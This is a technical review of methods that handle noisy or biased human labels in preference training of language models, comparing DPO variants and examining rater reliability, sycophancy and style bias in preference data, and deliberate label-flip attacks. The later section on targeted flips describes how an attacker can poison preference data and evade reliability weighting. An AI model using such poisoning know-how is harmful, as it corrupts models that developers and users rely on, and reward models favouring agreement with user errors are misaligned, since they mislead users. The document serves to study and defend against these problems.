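Even then, 50 labels leave considerable uncertainty. A rater with a true reliability of 0.9 will typically score within four points of 90%, and one with a reliability of 0.6 within seven points of 60%. For a rater who gets 45 of 50 right, the 95% Wilson interval, which Joglekar and colleagues use for agreement rates, runs from 79% to 96%. For 40 of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%. Fifty questions are therefore enough to distinguish a careful rater from a very careless one, but not reliably from an average one.

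Other kinds of evidence are weaker. The rate at which a rater's labels match the comparison is always ½ + ½ak, where k measures the quality of the comparison. It equals 1 for known answers. For two models, it is twice the stronger one's win rate minus 1. For an expert who labels the same ordinary pairs, it depends on how lopsided the preferences are. If every pair splits 84 to 16 and the expert's own verdict is a draw from that split, k is 0.46. The typical sampling error of the reliability estimate is

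√[m(1 − m)/n] / k,

where m is the match rate and n the number of labels.

| Evidence from 50 labels | k | Error at reliability 0.9 | Error at reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 1 | 4 points | 7 points |
| Two models, 98% win rate | 0.96 | 5 points | 7 points |
| Two models, 74% win rate | 0.48 | 14 points | 15 points |
| An expert's labels on 84–16 pairs | 0.46 | 14 points | 15 points |

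These errors apply when the developer knows k exactly. At a win rate of 74%, the careless rater would still appear more reliable than the careful one about once in 15 such comparisons.

Sampling error also makes equally reliable raters score differently. If all 227 MultiPref raters had a reliability of exactly 0.8 and each answered 50 test questions, the lowest score would be around 64% and the highest around 94%. A developer who discounted the lowest scorers would be responding only to chance.

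#### Checking by experts

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate how many labels an expert must check to tell a fully attentive rater from one whose attentiveness is below a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9. They derive a lower limit on the errors of any test, even one that uses the true preference probability of every pair. On three datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), reaching a reasonable error rate takes 100 to 500 checked labels per rater. On a fourth, Skywork, it takes far fewer because most pairs have a clear winner.

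Having an expert check a rater's labels is impractical for a company that assesses raters every week. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the expert has to check several hundred of them, the company might as well pay the expert to label the data. It would then also need some way to assess the expert.

The difference between Skywork and the other datasets suggests that checking raters on clear pairs would be a cheaper design. However, like an entrance test made of easy questions, it could miss raters who are unreliable only on harder pairs.

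#### Asking the rater again

Liu and colleagues recommend asking each rater some questions twice and comparing the two labels. In their model, the labels match with probability ½ + ½a(1 − δ), where δ accounts for attentive raters who change their minds. The quality of the comparison is now k = 1 − δ, which doesn't depend on whether other people agree. Repeats are more informative than an expert's labels whenever 1 − δ exceeds the expert's k.

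Liu and colleagues calculated this advantage for assumed values of δ, and it may be smaller in practice. In the small test described earlier, ChatGPT users repeated their choice three days later 68% of the time. If they were fully attentive, 1 − δ was only 0.36, which is worse than an expert's k on pairs that split 84 to 16. If they were partly inattentive, 1 − δ was higher, but we can't tell how much higher from the match rate.

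The model also treats δ as the same for everyone, although a careless rater is likely to be careless the second time too. If a rater's opinions are stable and they are equally attentive both times, the earlier formula for repeated pairs gives a match rate of ½ + ½a². Both factors in the product are the same unknown, so one rater can be scored without any outside comparison. A rater with a reliability of 0.9 would repeat their choice on about 41 of 50 pairs, one with a reliability of 0.6 on about 26, and one who guesses on about 25. A repeat test of this size can therefore identify careful raters but can't distinguish a careless rater from one who never reads the answers.

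## Do these methods produce better models?

Models trained with noise-corrected losses often score higher than models trained with plain DPO, but the reason is much less clear. A method can raise a score by discounting careless raters, by ignoring labels that contradict the model, or by pushing the model further from its starting point. The last of these has nothing to do with wrong labels.

### Tests with randomly flipped labels

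The easiest way to test a correction is to start with clean labels and flip some of them. Chowdhury and colleagues did this with film reviews from IMDb. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue a review positively from its opening words. They generated four reviews for each opening, compared them in pairs, and used a sentiment classifier to label which was more positive. They kept only pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training, and then flipped each label with probability 0.4.

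The table shows the average sentiment score of the trained models' reviews, where 1 is the most positive.

| Loss | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO did as well as DPO on clean labels. The standard deviation the paper gives for each score measures variation between individual reviews, not between repeated training runs. For DPO at 1,000 steps, it is 0.32, about what we would see if 88% of the reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

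The formulas for the three losses predict this order. The classifier decides every label, so all labels favour the better review before the flips and 60% do afterwards. With unlimited labels, DPO would settle at a margin of 0.41. Given the true flip rate, cDPO would settle at 0.08 and rDPO's margin would grow without limit. At the paper's setting of β = 0.1, DPO's margin multiplies the reference model's odds of the better review by 58, while cDPO's only about doubles them. DPO therefore learns the right preference but doesn't move far enough from the reference model.

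A lower β might fix this without any correction for flips. Halving β would square DPO's factor of 58, raising it to about 3,300. Chowdhury and colleagues used the same β for all the DPO-type losses, so their test doesn't show whether plain DPO with a lower β could match rDPO.

The task also suits rDPO unusually well. The correct label always favours the more positive review, so random errors cancel out over thousands of pairs. The sentiment score also doesn't penalise excessive praise, so a repetitive review full of it could still score close to 1.

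Smoothing raised the average score in the older recipe with a separate reward model, although it lowered the score in the other recipe. At the same flip rate, the older recipe averaged 0.78 with the ordinary reward-model loss, 0.87 with smoothed labels and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. Each result, in both recipes, seems to come from a single training run.

#### Flips in safety data

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, ran a similar test on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose labels record which of two answers is safer. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on about 27,000 pairs. Their method, CompassDPO, partly reverses the few labels in each batch that the model contradicts most strongly, and limits the influence of the labels with the highest loss. They compared it with several others, including Dr.DPO, which also guards against outlying labels. GPT-4.1 mini judged the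 win rates below. The starting model's win rate was 40.2%.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

rDPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 2.3 points with no added flips to 1.1 points with 30% added flips. CompassDPO's lead is 15.7 points with no added flips and about 13 points at the other three rates. A lead that came from correcting the added flips should grow as they become more common, so most of CompassDPO's advantage must come from something else. It may be correcting errors that were already in the data, or it may be a better way to train on this dataset.

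Liu and colleagues write that CompassDPO degrades "more gracefully" as more labels are flipped. Between 0% and 30% flips, its win rate falls by 4.8 points, compared with 2.4 for DPO. But CompassDPO improves more on the starting model when no labels are flipped, so it loses about 24% of its improvement, while DPO loses about 60%.

Results from the safety classifier MD-Judge support rDPO more strongly. As the rate of added flips rose from 0% to 30%, the share of unsafe answers rose from 57% to 69% for DPO and from 58% to 66% for rDPO. The lowest nonzero share in the paper is 0.13%, which suggests the test used roughly 800 prompts. With that many prompts, the difference between two models typically has a sampling error of more than two points, so rDPO's 3.4-point lead at a 30% flip rate is only weak evidence in its favor.

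#### How much do flips cost?

In the PKU test, no method in the table lost more than 2.2 points of win rate from any 10-point increase in the flip rate. On IMDb, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's average score from 0.99 to 0.88. The losses in these newer results are much smaller than those researchers often warn of in papers on robust training. *RE-PO*, for example, cites the 2024 study by Gao and colleagues for the claim that 10 points more label noise can lower win rates by tens of points.

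These results don't refute the older claim, which describes what can happen, not what usually happens. DPO had improved Pythia's win rate by only four points, so the flipped labels had little improvement to undo. But the results show that a 10% flip rate doesn't always do severe damage.

### Tests on data as collected

Flipping labels at random creates exactly the errors that cDPO and rDPO assume. The next table compares the same losses on datasets with no added flips.

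| Dataset | Model | DPO | cDPO or smoothed DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | GPT-2 Large | +22.2% | +18.3% | +24.3% |
| Helpful and harmless | Llama-2-7B | +45.8% | +39.2% | +51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Pythia-2.8B | 44.2 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 | 72.9 | 81.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 59.5 | 82.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
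| UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 29.7 | 28.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B | 40.8 | 41.3 | 37.3 |

The first two rows come from Chowdhury and colleagues and show the improvement in win rate over the starting model. The PKU rows are win rates from Liu and colleagues. The UltraFeedback rows come from *RE-PO* and show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The length control adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

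rDPO beats DPO in the first six rows and loses in the last two. The evidence from the helpful and harmless dataset is weaker than the size of the gains suggests. Chowdhury and colleagues used the flip rate that suited rDPO best and didn't tune cDPO separately. They also don't report how many comparisons the win rates rest on. The exact Llama figures (45.78%, 39.16% and 51.20%) match 76/166, 65/166 and 85/166, which hints at a small sample. If so, rDPO's lead over DPO could come from as few as nine comparisons.

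#### Why rDPO does worse on UltraFeedback

One possible reason is that rDPO pushes the model toward every recorded winner harder than DPO does, while cDPO pushes less hard. In five of the first six rows, the scores follow that order, with cDPO lowest and rDPO highest. The PKU experiments started from models with no safety training, so a harder push could improve them a lot. With Llama-3-8B, MD-Judge rated 27% of DPO's answers unsafe, compared with 38% for cDPO and 7% for rDPO. These scores don't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues measured those refusals separately.

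The UltraFeedback experiments instead started from models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions, and used pairs of answers sampled from those same models. Further training is less likely to help such models and can make their answers worse.

The errors may also violate rDPO's assumption that they are independent. The labels for the Llama experiment came from ArmoRM, a reward model. A reward model that scores a certain style too highly will make similar mistakes on similar pairs, and these don't cancel out as independent errors would.

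The assumed flip rate also matters, because overestimating it can leave rDPO's loss without a minimum. *RE-PO* doesn't report the rate it used for rDPO. A fair test would tune that rate for rDPO and β for plain DPO.

### RE-PO with one virtual rater

On UltraFeedback, RE-DPO (the DPO version of RE-PO) scored 35.5 with Mistral-7B and 44.1 with Llama-3-8B, gains of 7.0 and 3.3 points over DPO. The researchers treated every label as coming from the same virtual rater, so none of these gains can come from identifying unreliable raters.

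The method also improves results with losses other than DPO. *RE-PO* tested it with IPO and with SimPO and CPO, which don't need a reference model. The length-controlled score rose in all eight combinations of loss and model, by an average of 3.4 points. Label smoothing raised the score in four combinations and lowered it in four, for an average gain of 0.1 points.

The 7-point gain with Mistral is probably too optimistic, though. The researchers tried four starting values for the virtual rater's reliability:

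| Starting reliability | Length-controlled score |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30.9 |
| 0.90 | 35.5 |
| 0.75 | 31.1 |
| 0.55 | 31.4 |

The value 0.90 scores more than four points higher than the other three, which give almost the same result. We would expect the score to fall gradually on either side of the best value, so part of the gain may be luck. The researchers also varied how quickly the reliability estimate changes during training. Their main results use the setting that scored best on this same benchmark. The seven settings they didn't choose averaged 31.3, or 2.8 points above DPO.

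With the slowest updates, the reliability estimate barely changes, and RE-DPO is close to a marginal-likelihood loss with a fixed flip rate of 10%. This version had a length-controlled score of 30.9, 2.4 points above DPO. Without length control, it scored 27.8, slightly below DPO's 28.6.

### The missing control on MultiPref

MultiPref identifies its 227 raters, so RE-DPO could estimate each rater's reliability separately. The length-controlled score rose from 36.7 with DPO to 41.1 with RE-DPO for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral-7B. With a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the gains were 4.1 and 2.7 points, so they don't depend on a single judge.

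But RE-DPO differs from DPO on this dataset both by estimating each rater's reliability and by giving less influence to labels that contradict the model, as it did on UltraFeedback. Training RE-DPO again with a single reliability shared by all 227 raters could have separated the two effects. If Llama's score had stayed near 41, knowing who gave each label would have added little. If it had fallen to about 37, most of the gain would have come from telling the raters apart. *RE-PO* doesn't report this control in its main text or appendices.

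The results on the two datasets give no sign that separate reliabilities for each rater help. With one virtual rater on UltraFeedback, the gains were 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral, an average of 5.2. With 227 real raters on MultiPref, they were 4.4 and 3.0, an average of 3.7. This is only a loose comparison because the datasets differ in many other ways.

Another useful control would keep the 227 reliability estimates but shuffle the raters' names across the labels. Each name would then represent a random mix of people, with about the same true reliability as any other name, so any gain that remained couldn't come from discounting careless individuals. The real gain from separate reliabilities may be small anyway, because RE-PO estimated that most MultiPref raters had a reliability close to 1. Only the minority with much lower estimates could lose much influence.

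### RGPO's results

Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with training on simple averages of the raters' votes. They tested it with DPO, SimPO and IPO on two models and two datasets, and scored each result in three ways: AlpacaEval 2 with and without length control, and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions. RGPO raised the score in 32 of the 36 comparisons. They marked 15 of these improvements as statistically significant, but 10 of those were with SimPO, which was sometimes unstable. On HelpSteer2, plain SimPO lowered Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.6% before training to 12.3%. With RGPO, it fell only to 25.6%.

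With DPO the length-controlled gains were more modest:

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, real rater identities | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| HelpSteer2, label positions used as raters | +3.0 | +2.1 |

The gains are slightly smaller on MultiPref, where the method is given each rater's identity, than on HelpSteer2, where it is given only label positions. If the gains came mainly from discounting careless raters, we would expect them to be larger on MultiPref.

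#### What produces the gain?

Huang and colleagues also tested RGPO's two stages, reliability estimation and consensus weighting, separately by training Llama with DPO on MultiPref. For comparison, they ran DPO without the pairs raters said they were least confident about.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| DPO without low-confidence pairs | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
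| RGPO, reliability stage only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| RGPO, consensus weighting only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the reliability stage. But that stage also discards many more pairs as ties than simple averaging does, and the model may benefit from training on fewer ambiguous pairs. The confidence filter, which doesn't estimate rater reliability, is a rough test of this explanation. It came within 0.2 points of the reliability stage on Arena-Hard but produced only about a quarter of that stage's gain on the length-controlled score, so removing uncertain pairs probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

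The missing control is again a version that treats all raters alike. Huang and colleagues could have run the reliability stage with one table of error rates shared by all raters. That version could still discard ambiguous pairs, but it couldn't treat one rater as more reliable than another. Their main text doesn't report such a test. Cai and Li tested their attentiveness filter on simulated users, so their results can't replace this test.

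Giving disputed pairs much less weight didn't help. When the researchers multiplied the loss by the raw consensus score, which gave evenly split pairs no influence, the length-controlled score was 35.5, about the same as for plain DPO. The gentler formula they chose scored 38.3. They suggest that the raw scores made the training signal too weak. They also compared five versions of the weighting on AlpacaEval 2, which again makes the best result look a little better than it would on a new test.

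### How far can we trust the scores?

Many of the gains are only a few points, and the same model's scores can vary by a point or two between papers. *RE-PO* and Huang and colleagues both tested the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2. They reported length-controlled scores of 29.7 and 30.3, and ordinary win rates of 29.9% and 31.6%, respectively. Because the model was the same, differences in the evaluation settings, or chance, must explain these gaps.

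Scores would also vary if the training were repeated. *RE-PO* reports the spread over three runs for training time, but not for benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues' significance marks are more informative than scores alone, but if their test treats only the prompts as random, it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result. Small gains are more convincing when they recur across models and losses, as RE-PO's do, but the researchers should still report results from repeated runs.

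A model that improves on one benchmark may not improve on another. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama with plain SimPO on MultiPref, its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 30.3 to 60.5, but its Arena-Hard score fell slightly, from 36.9 to 36.1.

Model judges cause a problem for methods that estimate reliability by checking labels against a model. RE-PO treats a rater as reliable if their labels tend to agree with the language model being trained, and another language model then judges the result. If both models are biased toward long, confident answers, discounting the people who prefer short ones will raise the score, even if those people read every answer carefully. AlpacaEval's length control removes only part of this bias. Human judges who hadn't supplied any of the training labels would test the final model better.

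Researchers could also check the reliability estimates without training another model. They could give the MultiPref raters questions with known answers and see whether those with low estimated reliability make more mistakes.

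## What happens when raters make the same mistakes?

The methods described so far mostly assume that raters make errors independently. Under that assumption, two raters who agree are probably both right. But when several raters share a bias, their wrong labels also agree, and a method that estimates reliability from agreement can score the biased raters as the most reliable.

### Five raters, three of them biased

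Suppose five raters label the same pairs. Two are always right. The other three prefer long answers, so they all mislabel the same 30% of pairs, but they are right on the rest. All five agree on 70% of pairs, and the three biased raters outvote the two careful ones on the other 30%.

Dawid and Skene's method can start from a majority vote. The biased raters match the majority on every pair and the careful raters match it on 70% of pairs, so their first reliability estimates are 100% and 70%. In the next round, the method gives the biased raters' labels full weight and produces the same verdicts, so the estimates never change.

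The wrong solution fits the labels better than the true one, so a better algorithm for maximising the likelihood wouldn't help. In either solution, the perfect raters' labels follow with certainty from the answers that solution treats as true. Each imperfect rater multiplies the probability of the labels by 0.7 on a unanimous pair and by 0.3 on a split one.

| Solution | Unanimous pair | Split pair | Average log-probability |
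|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: biased raters 100%, careful raters 70% | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.3² = 0.09 | −1.22 |
| True: careful raters 100%, biased raters 70% | 0.7³ = 0.34 | 0.3³ = 0.03 | −1.83 |

The wrong solution has only two imperfect raters, while the true one has three. Over 100 pairs, the labels are more than 10²⁶ times as probable under the wrong solution as under the true one, and further labels from the same five people only increase that ratio. The model cannot represent a shared cause, so it treats the errors of three raters who all like long answers as independent.

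In this example, estimating a separate reliability for each rater does more harm than estimating one for all five. A model with a single reliability estimates it at about 87% and gives the majority's answer on a split pair an 87% chance of being right. With separate reliabilities, that chance rises to 100%. Both models choose the wrong answer on the same 30% of pairs, but the second gives those answers no chance of being wrong.

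A developer can detect the problem by applying the three-rater formula to different trios. A careful rater scores 70% alongside two biased raters, but 100% alongside the other careful rater and one biased rater. If errors were independent, a rater would get the same score in every trio, apart from sampling error. The developer can tell from the discrepancy that the raters form two blocs, but not which bloc is right.

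*RE-PO* compares raters with the language model being trained, but a model trained on the raters' labels can learn to prefer longer answers, which makes careful raters look unreliable. The guarantee in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* allows label flips to depend on features of the answers, but only if the initial fit already points in the right direction.

### Shared biases in real preference data

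The best recent measurements concern agreement with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and used a language model to grade how far each answer supported or challenged the user's claim. In a check on 299 answers, the model's judgement of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.

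| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful and harmless data) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (votes from users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Without the ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

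Much of this preference is not an error, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. On valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Cases where the user is wrong are a better test. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The bias therefore varies with who the raters are, which examples they see and what the instructions ask. These comparisons can't rule out that the more agreeable answers were also better in other ways.

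In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined style in 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which developers use to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list-like formatting, it was the recorded winner 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon.

These figures don't show that the formatting or jargon caused the choice. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The preference models tested, which included reward models trained on Skywork, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a reward model's (+0.36).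 List formatting was an exception. People liked it too, and reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs.

A reward model can have a stronger bias than the people whose labels trained it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that preference training greatly amplifies a slight preference for long answers. The paper also lists overconfidence as a reward-model bias, but this is weaker evidence about raters because the paper doesn't measure how often a confident tone misleads them.

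*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each prompt containing a misconception, the researchers sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On a significant portion of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward, so training on that reward would reinforce the error.

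Errors can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for errors caused by changes in the rater's state. For example, if a whole team grew tired late in a shift, its members could make correlated errors on unrelated pairs.

#### The effect of smoothing and correction

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the labels themselves, and Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a different remedy, so their results don't show whether cDPO or rDPO changes these biases. We can still predict the effect from the formulas. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and 59% of labels favour that one. The table shows what training converges to with many such labels, an assumed flip rate of 10% and β = 0.1.

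| Loss | Model's probability that the agreeing answer wins | Factor by which its odds rise |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.59 | 38 |
| cDPO | 0.57 | 18 |
| rDPO | 0.61 | 97 |

Smoothing weakens the bias along with every correct preference, while rDPO strengthens both. The marginal-likelihood loss settles at the same probability as rDPO.

### Errors that favour one direction

Some shared errors always push labels the same way, for example toward whichever answer comes first. As described earlier, Nishimori and colleagues merge the two directional flip rates into one average rate by randomly swapping the answers. They then use a symmetric loss, which needs no estimate of that rate. A loss ℓ is symmetric if

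ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) = K

for some constant K. With a flip rate of ε, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − ε) ℓ(h) + ε ℓ(−h) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(h) + εK.

If the loss is symmetric, the flips shrink it and add a constant, which leaves the minimum in the same place. The sigmoid loss σ(−h) is symmetric because its values at h and −h always sum to a constant, K = 1, but DPO's logistic loss is not.

The gradient weight of the sigmoid loss is σ(h)σ(−h), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.045 at margins of both 3 and −3. When the model is confident, a flipped label therefore has the same small weight as a correct one, whereas under DPO it has twenty times the weight of a correct one at a margin of 3. However, a symmetric loss can recover only the order of the answers, not how strong the preference is.

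Nishimori and colleagues prove that this order survives the flips under the following conditions:

- Both flip rates are below one half.
- The flip rates depend only on the direction of the true preference, not on the particular answers.
- The model gives each answer a score, and the loss depends only on the difference between two scores.
- The answer with the higher true reward wins more than half of unflipped comparisons.
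- Every possible pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data.
- Training finds the exact minimum with unlimited data.

The paper's example of a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers breaks the first condition. That rater's flip rate is 0 when GPT-4's answer is better and 1 when it is worse. When GPT-4's answer is worse, every label is wrong, so no loss function can recover the right order from those labels alone.

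Their proof averages the flip rates over all pairs and so omits a further condition, that the order in which raters see the answers must not depend on which answers they are. Suppose GPT-4's answer always comes first, and raters truly prefer it 30% of the time on some pair. Suppose also that labels for the first answer never flip, while 40% of labels for the second do. GPT-4's answer then wins 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58% of the recorded labels, so the labels reverse the raters' true preference even though both flip rates are below one half. Swapping the answers after labelling does not change the 58%.

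If half of the raters had seen the answers in the opposite order, GPT-4's answer would have won only 38% of the labels, and the ranking of the two answers would have survived. Developers can therefore prevent errors due to position by randomising the order in which raters see the answers. This would not correct a bias towards GPT-4's style, because raters who favour that style would favour it in either position.

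The experiments used only random flips, so they don't test directional errors. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 60.7%, compared with 55.5% for DPO. With no added flips, the sigmoid loss was already ahead of DPO, at 63.3% to 60.3%. The paper reports 55.2% for rDPO at the 40% flip rate, but the rDPO formula in its appendix adds the second term instead of subtracting it. If the code did the same, that result is for a rescaled cDPO.

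### Flips that someone chose

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour can deliberately flip the labels that matter most. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) compared such attacks with random errors. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 preference pairs derived from Reddit, a rate they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of how common attacks are. They trained a simple log-linear policy on fixed text features instead of a full language model.

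The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained policy and one trained by DPO on the clean labels. Lower is better, and 0 means the two policies are the same. "High-impact" flips are on the pairs whose reversal changes training most, and "targeted" flips push the policy toward a goal the attacker chose. The penalty in the last two rows keeps the policy close to its starting point.

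| Method | No flips | Random | High-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. Its gradient weights explain why. Reversing one label changes the total push on a pair by 1 under DPO and by 1/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO, which is 2.5 at a flip rate of 30%. Random flips push in many directions and largely cancel out, so rDPO can afford to amplify every label. An attacker's flips push in the same direction, and rDPO amplifies their combined effect too. Under cDPO, which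 Yang and colleagues didn't test, the change would be only 1 − 2ε, or 0.4.

#### What the defences guarantee

Yang and colleagues propose two defences, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K. Before training, Trim-K scores each pair by how much reversing its label would change the gradient, then removes the K pairs with the highest scores. It is not designed to identify which labels an attacker has changed. Soft-Trim-K keeps the highest-scoring pairs but gives them less weight.

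For both methods, the researchers prove an upper limit on how far training can drift from DPO on clean labels, whichever labels the attacker flips. The guarantee requires that

- the attacker flips no more than K labels,
- the policy is log-linear, and
- training stays within a bounded region around the starting parameters.

The limit doesn't guarantee that the defence will outperform plain DPO. Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K both did slightly worse than plain DPO against the targeted attack, partly because only 42% of the flipped pairs were among those with the highest scores. Against this attack, the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it only to 0.118.

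Defending against flipped labels also moves the policy further from the clean policy when nobody attacks. Trim-K matches DPO on clean labels in the table only because the researchers set K to 0 for that test. When they set K to 48,000 on clean data, the distance rose to 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. With the penalty, it was 0.069. In smaller tests on three datasets with only 5% of labels flipped, the penalised methods ended up two to three times as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO. These distances don't measure answer quality, so a larger one doesn't always mean a worse policy.

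A developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels an attacker flipped. In another test with 20% of labels flipped, the researchers chose the values of K that kept the policy closest to the clean one on held-out pairs. A real developer wouldn't have the clean policy for comparison, and even with it, only 15 of the 36 chosen values were large enough for the guarantee to apply.

Estimating each rater's reliability gives little protection against deliberate flips on a few chosen questions. A malicious rater who answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and reverses only the 50 they are targeting has a reliability of 95%. A method that weights labels by reliability would give that person's labels more weight than those of an honest rater who is right 90% of the time.

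### Remedies for shared errors

#### Modelling the correlation

A developer can change the noise model to allow shared errors within a bloc, so that a mistake shared by three raters counts once instead of three times. In the five-rater example, the labels then fit equally well whether the three raters share an error on 30% of pairs or the two do, with an average log-probability of −0.61 in both cases. This removes the false certainty, since either label for a split pair now has a 50% chance of being correct, but it doesn't identify the careful raters.

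Finding groups of raters who make the same mistakes requires raters who have labeled many of the same pairs. Any two MultiPref raters have too few pairs in common to show whether their errors coincide. A developer would have to group them by a tendency that can be measured across different pairs, such as how often each rater chooses the longer answer.

#### Modelling the bias

Another option is to give each rater a separate term for length. If L is an answer's length, rater k prefers A with probability

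σ[r_A − r_B + b_k(L_A − L_B)],

where b_k measures how much extra credit rater k gives to long answers. After fitting this model, the developer drops the length term and trains on the reward r alone.

The labels can show that one rater likes length more than another, but not how much length improves an answer. Adding 1 to every rater's length preference b_k and subtracting the length L from every answer's reward leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The developer therefore can't separate a preference that all raters share from quality without outside evidence. The developer has to decide how much a careful reader should value length, and the right amount may differ between a proof and a greeting.

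Bharadwaj and colleagues added rewritten answers that exaggerate an unwanted feature to the training data, and labelled them as the worse answer in each pair. Fine-tuning reward models on these pairs reduced the models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, held steady. This is direct evidence that a developer can reduce a known bias, although much of the disagreement remained.

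Correcting for one bias can make others worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that a correction for length may shift a model toward agreeing with the user and expressing confidence. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had good reason to want the longer answer.

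Removing a bias inside a trained reward model has had mixed results too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models switched from a right judgment to a wrong one when a user made a wrong suggestion. The researchers then removed the internal direction that separates agreement from disagreement. The rate fell in 17 of 20 combinations of model and test, in one case from 36.5% to 16.0%. It rose in the other three, and for one model on mathematics questions it went from 75.6% to 88.7%.

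#### An independent expert sample

A small sample of expert labels can show which bloc to trust, provided the experts don't share the bias. In the five-rater example, the developer should send the experts only pairs on which the blocs disagree. Suppose each expert label is right 90% of the time, errors are independent, and each bloc is initially equally likely to be the careful one. Each label then multiplies the odds in favour of the bloc it agrees with by 9, so three labels that agree with the same bloc make it 99.9% likely to be the careful one.

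This takes far fewer labels than the 100 to 500 that Liu and colleagues calculated for checking one rater's attentiveness, because the developer only has to choose between two explanations. Real blocs will be less clear-cut, and each may be right on some subjects, so the developer should check different kinds of question separately.

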